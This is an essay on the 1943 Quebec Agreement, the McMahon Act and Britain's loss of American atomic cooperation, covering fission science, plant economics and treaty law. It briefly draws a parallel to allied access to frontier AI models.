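# The Quebec Agreement, the McMahon Act and Britain's exclusion from the atomic partnership, and what they suggest for partners in AI development

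## What an atomic partner could share or withhold

The *Quebec Agreement*, which President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed on 19 August 1943, was a secret agreement between the United States and Britain on building an atomic bomb. It merged Tube Alloys, Britain's wartime bomb project, into the Manhattan Project, the much larger effort that the US Army ran under General Leslie Groves. (The name "Tube Alloys" was deliberately misleading, and the wartime agreements use it for atomic energy in general.) Two years later, American aircraft dropped the project's bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The partnership then broke down, and in the summer of 1946 the US Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon, which made most of the exchange of atomic information between the two countries a crime. Britain built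 its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and regained full cooperation only in 1958.

The order of events makes Britain's exclusion puzzling. The British government authorised a bomb project in August 1941, before Roosevelt approved a faster American programme that October at a meeting about the British conclusions. Britain then obtained Roosevelt's signature on a promise of "full and effective collaboration". Within three years, Congress had shut Britain out by ordinary legislation, in clauses that mention neither Britain nor the agreement.

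Two facts explain much of Britain's exclusion from the atomic partnership without assuming bad faith. "Atomic information" covered several different things, which a partner could share or withhold separately. And the president signed the Quebec Agreement, but Congress never enacted it.

### Fission and the size of the plants

An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the project, explains that medium-sized nuclei hold together most tightly, so splitting a very heavy nucleus into two medium-sized ones releases energy. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split into two unequal fragments, with masses of about 140 and 90 on the atomic scale, and release a few more neutrons. Those neutrons can split other nuclei, producing a chain reaction. If each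 fission causes two more, about eighty doublings are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. A small lump cannot sustain a chain reaction because too many neutrons escape through its surface. The smallest amount that can is called the critical mass.

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in weight. Only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily enough for a bomb. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them using a weight difference of little more than one percent.

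In gaseous diffusion, one of the methods the Manhattan Project used, pumps push a uranium gas through a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. The speed of a gas molecule varies inversely with the square root of its weight. The two kinds of molecule in the gas, uranium hexafluoride, weigh 349 and 352 units, so one barrier can raise the ratio of light to heavy by a factor of at most √(352/349), or about 1.0043. To go from 0.7 percent uranium-235 to 90 percent, that ratio has to rise more than a thousandfold, which takes over 1,600 barriers in series even if every one works perfectly. The project combined this method with others. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, written in April 1945, Groves described how two diffusion plants, one using gas and one using heat, passed partly enriched uranium to an electromagnetic plant for the final concentration.

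Using plutonium avoided the separation problem. Engineers stacked graphite blocks into a large cube called a pile, ran tubes through it and filled the tubes with uranium cylinders in aluminium jackets. Neutrons from the uranium-235 kept a controlled chain reaction going, and some of the uranium-238 absorbed neutrons and turned into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. Groves pointed out that chemists can separate plutonium from uranium because it is a different element. This route required industrial reactors, and chemical works to process the irradiated uranium.

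Both routes were expensive. The project cost nearly $2 billion and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Over 80 percent of the money went on building and running the plants that made the uranium-235 and plutonium, and much less went on the bomb laboratory and the physics. With Britain at war and within range of German bombers, the two governments agreed that building large plants twice would waste resources. The plants were built in the United States, and most of the experience of running them was gained there.

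### Four kinds of atomic knowledge

The partners' combined assets can be divided into basic science, weapon design, plant design and operation, and raw material. A country could have plenty of one and almost none of another.

Basic science means how nuclei behave: which ones split, which neutrons split them, and what they release. Very little of this was ever secret. Smyth noted that nearly a hundred papers on fission had appeared by December 1939, and his list of what was "generally known in June 1940, both here and abroad" includes the fact that slow neutrons split uranium-235 but not uranium-238. Anyone with a good physics library could learn this, in Germany as well as in Britain and America. Nobody had achieved a chain reaction by then, although several ways of trying for one were already in print. A government could learn from the published science that a bomb might be possible, but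 would still be a very long way from having one.

Weapon design is the knowledge of how to bring the material together fast enough to explode. The simpler method is a gun that fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. The harder one is implosion, in which shaped explosive charges squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The Americans treated implosion as a low-priority fallback until 1944, when they confirmed that plutonium from their reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, would contain too much of the isotope plutonium-240 to work in a gun. For a time they were building an enormous plutonium plant without a proven weapon that could use the plutonium. Conversely, a physicist could carry the whole implosion design home in his head to a country that had no plutonium.

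Plant design and operation covers the piles, the barriers and the chemical works, and the practical knowledge needed to run them without damaging them. Much of its value lay in knowing what not to try. The builders of the plutonium plant had to design it while the research was still going on, so they investigated many alternative processes and every cause of failure they could think of, even improbable ones. Smyth judged that a large share of the results from the end of 1942 to the end of 1944 would never be used, at least for their intended purpose. A partner who received the finished design could skip most of this work, but one who received only the science would have to repeat a good part of it.

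Britain ended up in that second position. The Quebec Agreement had already set a looser rule for plants than for research, and when Britain decided after the war to build its own production reactors, it needed American industrial know-how. President Harry Truman answered that a later promise of "full and effective cooperation", which he had signed, applied only to basic scientific information. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic affairs, records the exchange. It is an American official's summary for American readers, but it reports the British complaint at some length, and the two sides disputed only whether Washington was obliged to share the know-how, not whether Britain lacked it.

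Raw material means uranium ore, and thorium, which can also serve as a source of nuclear fuel. It belongs with the others because governments bargained with it in the same way, although ore is not strictly knowledge and only knowing where the deposits lie comes close. Belgium is the clearest case. It had the richest known source of uranium in its colony, the Congo, but had to negotiate for nearly everything else. In September 1944 Belgium's foreign minister, Spaak (1944), sent the American ambassador in London the terms of an agreement on uranium and thorium ores. By May 1947 a Belgian memorandum, which Kirk (1947), the American ambassador in Brussels, passed on to Washington, treated it as common knowledge that the Congo's entire output went to the United States and Britain. Yet in 1951 Belgium was still presenting its two customers with a four-year atomic energy programme. The State Department's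 *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom* shows that the Belgians had by then asked who would help to finance such work.

These four also differ in what a partner keeps when the partnership ends. Nobody can take back a scientific result or a weapon design once a partner has learned it. Plant knowledge goes out of date, because the plants keep changing after the partner stops hearing about them. An ore supplier can withhold future shipments but can't take back the stockpile the buyer has already built up. A government that expects to lose its partner therefore has reason to care which kind of help it gets first.

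### Treaty, executive agreement and statute

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for American legislators, sets out the legal categories. In American usage, a treaty is an international agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the Senate has approved it. An executive agreement is also binding between the governments, but the president makes it without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. Congress may authorise such an agreement through ordinary legislation, or an earlier treaty may allow for it. When the president relies only on his own constitutional powers, lawyers call it a sole executive agreement. A statute, by contrast, is domestic law that both houses of Congress pass and the president normally signs.

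Commentators estimate that executive agreements account for more than 90 percent of the international agreements the United States makes. They are common partly because they are easy. The ore agreement with Belgium took two letters. Spaak wrote to Winant, the American ambassador in London, who replied the same day that the American and British governments approved the terms and that the exchange of letters would itself be the agreement, effective that day.

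The Quebec Agreement was nearly as quick. The British treaty record, UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), gives the same date for signature and entry into force. The Senate had not voted on it and no act of Congress had authorised it, so under Mulligan's categories it looks like a sole executive agreement, the weakest binding form.

An executive agreement is weak protection against a later act of Congress that conflicts with it. American courts give treaties that they can apply directly, and executive agreements that Congress has authorised, the same rank as statutes. If one of these conflicts with a statute, the later one wins. The Supreme Court explained in 1888 that courts should follow the "latest expression of the sovereign will". Sole executive agreements, which a president makes without Congress's authorisation, do not always have equal rank. Courts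 have held that they give way to federal statutes on matters that the Constitution expressly places within Congress's authority. Otherwise, a president and a foreign prime minister could repeal an act of Congress between them. An executive agreement of 1943 that conflicted with a statute of 1946 would therefore lose because it was earlier, and probably also because it ranked lower.

A defender of the Quebec Agreement could have argued that running a secret weapons project with an ally was the business of the commander in chief. Mulligan explains that a sole executive agreement may survive a conflict with Congress if it concerns a power that belongs to the president alone, such as recognising a foreign government. This would have been a respectable position during the war, but it is much harder to hold for peacetime, against a Congress that had just legislated on the subject. In a 1952 Supreme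 Court opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" when a president acts against Congress's expressed will. That opinion came six years after the McMahon Act, however, and the rulings Mulligan cites against sole executive agreements begin in 1953. The case against the Quebec Agreement is therefore a strong inference from later law, and a lawyer in 1946 would have had less law to rely on.

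The McMahon Act left little room for the argument anyway. Its rules could be overridden only by a treaty that the Senate had approved or an agreement that Congress had approved, and only if it was made after the Act. The Quebec Agreement was made before the Act and had neither approval.

None of this releases the United States from its international obligations. The American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* points out that when Congress overrides an earlier treaty in domestic law, the United States is in breach of its obligation to its treaty partner. The same holds in principle for any binding agreement. But American courts will not enforce the partner's claim. The Supreme Court wrote in 1884 that a treaty depends for its enforcement on "the interest and the honor of the governments" that made it.

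Secrecy weakened even that, because Britain could hardly appeal to public opinion over an agreement that it did not publish until 1954. A second promise was even more fragile. Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York state, in September 1944, which said that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". After Roosevelt died the following April, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for a photocopy.

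### The present question

Allied governments and many companies now depend on American developers for AI that they cannot easily make themselves, and the 2026 restrictions on access to some of the most capable systems have made what they can rely on a practical question. These systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some outside bodies have pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tests frontier models under voluntary arrangements with their developers. Such an arrangement has less formal standing than any of the atomic arrangements, because the American government is not a party to it and it is therefore not an international agreement. The developer could end it without any action by Congress. A developer can also choose not to release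 a model and still benefit from it through internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company, whether or not a release follows. Its partners may never be able to test or buy that model.

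## 1940 to July 1943: how Britain lost its lead and was first cut off

Britain's early lead was mostly in calculation. Before 1940, physicists who considered a uranium bomb generally assumed it would need tons of material, because they were thinking of natural uranium. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need if the fast neutrons from each fission kept the chain reaction going. They found that a metal sphere with a radius of 2.1 centimetres, or about one kilogram, could be enough, according to *Crucial?*, a history of Britain's part in the bomb (Lee, 2022).

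The critical radius depends on how far a fast neutron typically travels before it splits a nucleus. Frisch and Peierls overestimated how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, so their radius of 2.1 centimetres was too small. A uranium sphere of that radius weighs about three-quarters of a kilogram. The true radius for a bare sphere is about 8.7 centimetres, roughly four times theirs. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, the true mass is about seventy times greater, or a little over 50 kilograms. (A heavy casing that reflects neutrons back into the metal reduces this a good deal.) The mistake did little harm, since a separation plant might conceivably produce tens of kilograms in wartime, but not tons.

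The two men were free to do this work partly because, as enemy aliens, they could not join Birmingham's secret radar project. Their head of department, Mark Oliphant, passed the memorandum to the government's scientific advisers, who set up a committee code-named MAUD. In the summer of 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible. It estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant producing a kilogram a day would cost about £5 million, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

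These conclusions had little immediate effect in Washington. John Cockcroft, a member of the committee, had already shared its early findings there in the autumn of 1940, on a mission that gave the Americans many of Britain's scientific secrets. But Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, did not act on the final reports. Oliphant flew over in August 1941, officially to discuss radar, and complained that Briggs had a "mild mania about this secrecy business". He explained the findings to Briggs's committee himself, then took the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist at Berkeley. Lee shows that he had no official authority to do this.

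On 9 October 1941, Vannevar Bush and Vice President Henry Wallace briefed President Roosevelt on British and American research, as Bush (1942) later reminded him in *Bush-FDR Letter*. Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency then in charge of the American work. The British contribution probably saved the Americans some months, because they could start thinking about how to make a bomb rather than whether one was possible. Those months matter a good deal in a race, but Lee judges that the United States would have beaten Germany to the weapon even without British support, and the size of the later American effort makes that hard to dispute.

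### The offer of October 1941

Two days after the briefing, Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that they "correspond or converse" about the subject so that their efforts "may be coordinated or even jointly conducted". Churchill took two months to reply, and then sent only a cool message that he and his advisers were considering the matter.

The British held back partly because they were ahead, and sharing what they knew meant risking control of the project. The United States was also still neutral, and Churchill, disappointed by how little help it had given, had been reluctant to trade scientific secrets without "something very definite in return". His advisers doubted that a neutral country could keep the secret, a concern the Americans would soon raise about Britain.

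Lee counts the delay among Churchill's graver errors in dealing with the Americans. It was certainly a missed chance, but it is less clear how much an early acceptance would have secured. Roosevelt had offered a conversation with no terms attached, and the American interest in keeping control grew with the project. Lee also reports a recent argument that Washington moved towards a monopoly as soon as a bomb looked credible. Accepting in 1941 would have put British engineers inside the American project before the Army took it over. Removing them later would have been awkward, but the Americans might have done it anyway.

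British scientists who visited America in early 1942 found the Americans already ahead. In mid-1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was losing its bargaining value, and that "unless we capitalise it quickly" the Americans would outstrip Britain. He wanted to merge the two projects while Britain still had something to contribute.

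Churchill thought he had already settled the terms of the partnership in June 1942, when he proposed to Roosevelt at Hyde Park that the two countries pool their information and work on equal terms. Roosevelt's answer is uncertain. The International Churchill Society (2013) describes an unwritten agreement on unrestricted sharing, while Lee writes that the president was no longer interested in equal terms. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks says that State Department historians found no official record of what the two men discussed, so it is hard to choose between these accounts. Roosevelt probably said something friendly and general, and Churchill took it as a commitment, but no document obliged the American officials who ran the project to treat it as one.

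### The two programmes in December 1942

By the end of 1942 the American programme was much larger than Britain's. Bush, who chaired the committee supervising the project, described it to the president in the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), in the National Security Archive's collection. He estimated that the whole programme would cost about $400 million, of which the Army had already made $85 million available. The total included $150 million for a diffusion plant of 4,600 units and $100 million for a plutonium plant. The Americans had acquired or were acquiring sites in Tennessee and New Mexico, and on 2 December their scientists in Chicago had achieved the first controlled chain reaction. Bush thought there was a good chance of producing bombs by the middle of 1945.

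The British planned to test their diffusion process in a small model plant the following spring, but they did not intend to build a full-scale plant even if the model worked. A second group, experimenting with heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen, which slows neutrons without absorbing many), was moving to Canada. It had announced no plans for production either.

Bush's figures also suggested that the MAUD committee had underestimated both the cost of a diffusion plant and the material needed for each bomb. His plant was meant to produce a kilogram a day, the same output the committee had priced at £5 million. At the wartime exchange rate of about four dollars to the pound, the American estimate was more than seven times higher. Bush estimated that an efficient bomb would need 25 kilograms, so a plant that the committee had expected to supply about three bombs a month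 would supply only about one.

### Conant's rule

By late 1942 the Army had also taken charge of the American project. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* had recommended turning the work over to the War Department once production plants were under way. British and American scientists had been exchanging results fairly freely, but someone now had to decide whether to share information about the production plants too.

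James Conant, the president of Harvard and Vannevar Bush's closest colleague on the project, thought the United States should not tell the British how to produce uranium-235 or plutonium. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces his letter to Bush of 14 December 1942. Conant argued that the only reason for allies to share secret military information was to help win the war they were both fighting. Britain was not going to produce either material during the war, so he reasoned that sharing the methods would not help the war effort and withholding them would not be unfair.

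Bush reused much of Conant's wording in his report to Roosevelt the next day, which set out three choices: end the exchange, open everything including production, or share information "only to the extent that it can be used now by the recipient". He recommended the third, and Roosevelt approved it at the end of December. In January 1943 Conant turned it into a working rule that a partner would receive information on designing and building new weapons only if it could use it during the war.

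Bush's report had already worked through the consequences for each part of the project.

| Field | British work in late 1942 | What the Americans would share |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | None | Nothing |
| Gaseous diffusion | A process well into development, with a model plant due for testing | Everything, between the American firms building the plant and the British working on the same problem |
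| Plutonium and heavy water | Experiments by the group moving to Canada | Scientific research, but no plant designs |
| Bomb design | Theoretical work, including the critical-mass calculations | Nothing from the secret laboratory in New Mexico |

The rule worked heavily against Britain, though it sounds neutral. Bush acknowledged that the British had no plans for a full-scale diffusion plant because they lacked the workers and supplies and were now relying on the Americans to build at that scale. Britain had left production to the United States, which now treated Britain's lack of production as grounds for telling it nothing about the subject. Any partner that accepted such a division of labour, however sensible, would fail Conant's test.

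Diffusion was the only industrial process that stayed open, and the only one where British knowledge could still help the American engineers. Bush thought that losing that help would hinder them "somewhat". Bomb design is harder to reconcile with the rule, because Bush proposed to close it completely even though the British had done serious work on it and it needed physicists rather than a factory.

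He warned Roosevelt in a covering letter, also in the National Security Archive (1942), that the British would "undoubtedly object" to an exchange that left out plants and production. He attached a letter from Wallace Akers, the director of Tube Alloys, and a summary of the two sides' views in parallel columns. Roosevelt therefore had the British case in front of him when he chose to restrict the exchange.

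### The American reasons

Conant's stated reason was the war, and he added that secrecy would be easier to control if the information stayed in the United States. The worry about secrecy was reasonable, because the project was so large that far too many people already knew something about it, and Klaus Fuchs, a member of the later British mission, turned out to be a Soviet spy. Wellerstein agrees with Conant on this point but notes that he was wrong to think the British had little to contribute.

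In September 1942 Britain signed an agreement with the Soviet Union to exchange information on new weapons, which gave officials in Washington another reason to be nervous about Moscow. Stimson, the Secretary of War, brought it to Roosevelt's attention that December, as the president was deciding on the atomic exchange with Britain. If the Americans told the British how to build a bomb, the British might be obliged to share some of that information with the Soviets. The British did not want to pass it on, and when Churchill made his case the following summer, he named the Soviet Union alongside Germany as a country that must not get the weapon first. That addressed the suspicion about his intentions, but he could not easily undo the agreement.

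Wellerstein reports that Bush and Conant also suspected the British of seeking a commercial advantage in atomic power after the war. Akers's background fed this suspicion, because he came from Imperial Chemical Industries, Britain's largest chemical company, which would be an obvious candidate to build atomic plants in peacetime. Conant did not mention this suspicion in his December letter.

The Americans were also thinking beyond winning the war. Bush told Roosevelt that atomic power could "greatly influence the entire world economic relationship" and that if other nations built such plants, the United States must be among them. Conant claimed that if any country had national rights in the field, plutonium was a strictly American invention. This overstated the American role, since Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather at Cambridge had been investigating the same element as an explosive.

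### The Montreal laboratory

The heavy-water group felt the restriction first. It had begun in Paris, where French physicists worked out that heavy water would be an ideal material for a reactor. The French obtained Norway's whole stock just before the German invasion and shipped it to England when France fell. In late 1942 most of the group moved from Cambridge to a new laboratory in Montreal under Hans von Halban, one of the Paris physicists. The British hoped the move would bring them closer to American supplies and colleagues.

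The Montreal laboratory needed tons of heavy water and a good deal of purified uranium, and it got neither. The nearest heavy-water plant was at Trail, in British Columbia, but the United States had financed it. Bush was willing to let Montreal have the first output if the laboratory gave American engineers everything it learned, but he did not offer any plant designs in return. The British refused these terms. Canadian uranium was no easier to get, because the Americans had contracted for the output of the country's main producer.

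By June 1943 the work had practically stopped. Morale was poor, and the Canadian government was considering closing the laboratory. Some very good physicists had moved across the Atlantic and had almost nothing to experiment on.

In theory the Canadians could have retaliated, and Bush had considered the possibility. He calculated that Trail would produce half a ton of heavy water a month from the summer of 1943, while American plants would be making at least two tons a month by January 1944. Losing Trail would slow the American programme but "not cripple it". He was more worried about ore, because he did not yet know how much uranium the United States could find in Colorado. But he already had enough in hand or on the way for the entire wartime programme, so ore would have been more useful as a bargaining counter before the Americans bought it.

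### Could Britain have built a bomb alone?

Britain's obvious answer to Conant's rule was to start production itself. In the spring of 1943 Churchill asked what an independent project would require. The Tube Alloys staff estimated that a diffusion plant producing a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost up to £50 million to build in wartime Britain, ten times the MAUD figure and somewhat more than Bush expected to pay. The alternative was a plutonium reactor, which would have to be built in Canada and might take five years. The whole scheme would need about 20,000 workers, half a million tons of steel and 500,000 kilowatts of electricity. Many of the workers would have to be highly skilled, and all would have to come from other war work.

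Britain almost certainly could not have done this before the war ended, since a five-year project begun in 1943 would have finished in 1948. The estimates were probably too low as well, since the American programme that Bush priced at $400 million eventually cost nearly $2 billion. Even with that money, and with factories no German bomber could reach, the Americans did not test a bomb until July 1945.

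Britain probably could not have built a bomb alone during the war. Its science was good enough for a credible start, and it did later succeed without American help, but that programme began in 1947, in peacetime, drew on scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and still took until 1952. The wartime staff reached the same conclusion and advised Churchill to try the Americans again before committing himself to a separate British project.

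### From Churchill's telegrams to the London meeting

Churchill had been trying to restore the exchange of information since January, when he raised the matter with Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, at the Casablanca conference. The Churchill Archives Centre (1943) catalogues a telegram of 23 January in which he told Anderson that he was getting personal assurances, but that it was better not to send any instructions by telegraph from Casablanca. Nothing had changed by 16 February, when, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943), he reminded Hopkins of his promise that it "would be put right" and complained that the War Department was asking to be told about British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs".

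The Office of the Historian's *List of papers* shows that Hopkins asked on 24 February for precise details of the misunderstanding. Churchill sent two messages three days later, one of them a history of the whole relationship. On 20 March he asked again for a reply, and Hopkins assured him that one would come soon. In April Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, also asked. Hopkins (1943), in *The President's Special Assistant (Hopkins) to the British Foreign Secretary (Eden)*, promised a full telegram on Monday, explaining that the subject had "many ramifications". The editors of the American diplomatic papers never found that telegram and presume that Hopkins did not send it.

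Churchill went to Washington in May. On the 25th his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, met Hopkins and Bush and conceded under questioning that Britain wanted the manufacturing information so that it could make its own bomb after the war (Bush (1943), *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting, 3:30 p.m*). This somewhat eased the suspicion that Britain's motives were commercial, but it confirmed Conant's main objection, that the request had nothing to do with winning the present war. Yet the next day Churchill cabled Anderson that Roosevelt had agreed to resume the exchange. According to his telegram, also at the Churchill Archives Centre, the decision rested on the understanding that the weapon would be ready for use in this war. Within two days, the British had justified the same request to different Americans on different grounds.

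Roosevelt did not tell Bush what he had agreed. When they met on 24 June, Bush told the president what Cherwell had said and left without new orders. American policy did not change for another month.

On 22 July, Churchill, Anderson and Cherwell met Stimson and Bush in London. Churchill said that he had no interest in the commercial side. He wanted Britain to have the weapon after the war to protect its future independence, and he warned that without a full exchange of information Britain would have to start its own project, even though that would be wasteful. The meeting produced a five-point plan that covered free exchange, limits on using or disclosing the weapon, and British acceptance of whatever commercial terms the president thought fair. Stimson promised to present it to Roosevelt.

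Roosevelt had already given way. On 20 July Hopkins had told Roosevelt that his commitment to Churchill was firm and that he would have to go through with it, and Roosevelt instructed Bush to "renew" the full exchange. Bush was abroad by then, and the message reached him with "review" in place of "renew", so he went on bargaining in London over an exchange that the president had already ordered.

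Lee treats the London meeting as a failure that sent Churchill back to Roosevelt. That seems too harsh, because the five points reappear in the agreement the two leaders signed at Quebec four weeks later. Churchill may have needed to give up the commercial rights, even though Roosevelt had given his word without that concession. Roosevelt's word had produced nothing since January, and the concession was meant for Bush and Conant, who would be running the exchange.

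## August 1943: the terms of the Quebec Agreement

Churchill had draft terms ready within a week of the London meeting. According to the Office of the Historian's list of papers, he sent them to Stimson on 29 July, and Bush and Anderson exchanged comments and revised drafts between 3 and 6 August. Conant had already written to Bush to oppose a complete "interchange", the term used in 1940s documents for exchanging atomic information.

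Bush later reminded Conant, in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, that he had advised Roosevelt only on wartime interchange and had expressly left Churchill's political and post-war points alone. Roosevelt therefore had no advice from the man who knew the project best on the articles about using the bomb and post-war commerce. Bush did negotiate the article on interchange, which follows American policy closely. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, nothing in it contradicted the existing American rules, and Anderson's one important gain was a joint committee to oversee the work.

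Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement on 19 August at the Citadel in Quebec, where they were meeting mainly to plan the invasion of France. The text has a preamble and five articles and fills four sheets of the Citadel's notepaper.

### The preamble and the promises about the bomb

The *Quebec Agreement* opens with three reasons for collaborating: finishing the project was vital to "our common safety in the present War"; pooling British and American brains and resources might finish it sooner; and duplicating large plants would waste war resources, which was why far more of the expense had fallen on the United States. These reasons were uncontroversial in 1943, but because all three concern the war, they later gave American officials grounds for reading the whole agreement narrowly. Arneson told his State Department colleagues that the agreement's "sole object" had been to complete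 the weapon as early as possible for that war.

In the first article, the two governments promise never to use the bomb against each other. Britain gained more from this at first, because only the United States would have bombs in the near future. Only this article uses the word "never", which suggests that the signatories meant the promise to outlast the war. Neither side could enforce it, since the text provides for no inspections, penalties or court, and the agreement alone was unlikely to deter a government that was prepared to bomb its ally.

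The second article requires each country to get the other's consent before using the bomb against anyone else. Because Britain had no bombs of its own, in practice this gave Britain a say over American bombs and the Americans nothing equivalent. In the American diplomatic papers, a footnote to the agreement Roosevelt and Churchill signed describes British concurrence as a requirement, and the Americans obtained it in 1945 before using the bomb on Japan.

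The agreement does not specify who gives consent, in what form, or how much warning the other side must have. Britain could refuse consent, but it had no means of stopping an American aircraft. If the United States had gone ahead anyway, Britain could have protested privately or withdrawn its scientists, but secrecy ruled out a public appeal.

Under the third article, neither government could give third parties "any information about Tube Alloys" without the other's consent. This mattered more to the Americans, who were still uneasy about Britain's weapons agreement with the Soviet Union. It also restricted them, since they could no longer bring another country into the project without Britain's consent. Either government could respond to a leak by withholding whatever it had not yet shared, but the threat was stronger coming from the United States because it had the plants.

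The article offered no protection against spies. On 4 September, sixteen days after the signing, the Soviet agent Ursula Kuczynski reported details of the agreement to Moscow. She had probably got them from Klaus Fuchs.

### The president's power over British industry

Britain's largest concession is in the fourth article, the only one that explicitly deals with the post-war period. It lets the president set the terms on which the two countries will deal with any industrial or commercial advantages after the war. Churchill "expressly disclaims any interest" in these beyond what the president considers "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world".

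The last phrase hardly limited the president, because he was the judge of what was fair. The joint committee could interpret the agreement, but its American members were unlikely to overrule their own president. If Britain had started an atomic power industry without American terms, he could have called it a breach and stopped the flow of information, whereas Britain would have struggled to show that he had broken the agreement by setting harsh terms.

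The article does not cover weapons, so it did not stop Britain from building a bomb after the war. But a reactor produces heat and plutonium together, and the text has no rule for separating a military programme from a commercial one, so a president who wanted to obstruct a British reactor could have called it industrial.

### The Combined Policy Committee

The fifth article created the Combined Policy Committee to direct the joint work from Washington. Its American members were Stimson, Bush and Conant. The British members were Field Marshal Sir John Dill, who headed Britain's military mission in Washington, and Colonel John Llewellin, a member of parliament serving there as a resident minister. The sixth seat went to C. D. Howe, Canada's munitions minister. A letter in the Churchill Archives Centre shows that Churchill proposed a Canadian seat to Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister,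 on 11 August, because of Canada's part in the project. Canada did not sign the agreement, so strictly speaking it was a third party, and the two governments had promised to keep atomic information from third parties. By giving Canada a seat, they presumably consented to share some of that information with it.

The committee had four jobs:

- to agree on the programme of work in the two countries
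- to keep every section of the project under review
- to allocate materials, apparatus and plant that were in short supply
- to settle questions about what the agreement meant and how to apply it

These were wide powers, but the committee held them "subject to the control of the respective Governments", and the agreement had no provision for a chairman or a voting rule. The Americans had half the seats, so even by voting together the British and Canadian members could only tie. A tie favoured the Americans, who already had the plants and the data. Britain could then only go back to Roosevelt, as Churchill had been doing since January.

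The committee was still useful to the British because it gave them a regular place to raise complaints. For most of 1943 they had depended on Hopkins answering their telegrams. But they would now be complaining to Bush and Conant, who had devised the restrictions.

The committee did not start work at once. On 20 August, Churchill telegraphed Anderson that the agreement had been signed and gave him the names of the committee's members, according to the Churchill Archives Centre. Three days later, Bush was still awaiting instructions in Washington. In a memorandum to Roosevelt, reproduced in *America at war! (1941--)*, an online collection of wartime documents, he explained that the next step was to convene the committee to "lay down rules for security" and arrange meetings between the scientists. Until it did so, British scientists could not know what the agreement entitled them to learn.

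### Three levels of interchange

The rest of the fifth article sets different rules for different people and subjects.

| Level of interchange | Subject | Who could take part | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All sections of the project | Committee members and their immediate technical advisers | None |
| Full and effective | Scientific research and development | People in the two countries | Both had to be working in the same section of the field |
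| Ad hoc | Design, construction and operation of large plants | Whoever a particular arrangement covered | The arrangement had to help finish the project as early as possible, and the committee had to approve it |

Complete interchange applied to very few people. Neither British member was a scientist, so its value depended on their advisers, and the word "immediate" kept that group small. The other two levels preserved much of Conant's rule that a partner should receive only what it could use during the war. A British scientist could get research results only in a subject he was already working on, and plant information only if giving it to him would speed up the bomb.

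Suppose a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory is designing a heavy-water reactor in the autumn of 1944. He asks the Americans for their measurements of how uranium absorbs neutrons. He also asks how the engineers at Hanford stop the cooling water from corroding the aluminium jackets around the uranium, and how they chemically extract the plutonium.

A researcher in Montreal who is neither a member of the Combined Policy Committee nor an immediate adviser to one has no right to complete interchange under this clause. A British adviser in Washington may know what the researcher needs, but the clause covers exchanges among members and advisers, so it gives the adviser no right to send that information to Montreal.

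The physicist has a better chance if he calls his request research. Neutron absorption is a scientific question, and physicists in Chicago are also working on reactors, so he should get those measurements if the Americans accept that heavy-water and graphite reactors belong to the same section of the field. The jackets and the chemical works are harder to describe as research because they are part of the design and operation of a large plant. He needs an ad hoc arrangement for those.

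His request fails because the arrangement has to appear necessary or desirable for finishing the project "at the earliest moment", and a reactor that Montreal is still designing will not produce plutonium in time for the war. His strongest reason for asking is that Britain will want its own reactors after the war, but that does not count under this condition. He can ask the British members to challenge the decision in the committee, but he will not get the Hanford data if the Americans disagree. In September 1944 the committee in fact approved a very similar limit for the Montreal laboratory, which could have data from American research reactors but not from the production reactors at Hanford or on the chemistry of plutonium.

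A British expert on gaseous diffusion would have had a much better chance of getting plant information. Kellogg, the company designing the American diffusion plant, wanted British comments on its plans, so sharing them could speed up the project. The Americans therefore shared plant information most freely where they needed British help, which left Britain with the least access in the areas where it had most to learn.

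### What the text leaves out

The agreement has no expiry date and no procedure for leaving it. The promises about using the bomb and disclosing information have no time limit, and the commercial article would make no sense if the agreement ended with the war. But the fifth article provides for exchanging information as a means of "bringing the project to fruition", and the project arguably reached fruition when the first bombs worked. On that reading, Britain could lose its access to information while the president kept his power over Britain's atomic industry. The British could reply that two governments planning for post-war profits must have expected to remain partners after the war. Both readings are reasonable, and only a committee on which both governments sat had the authority to choose between them.

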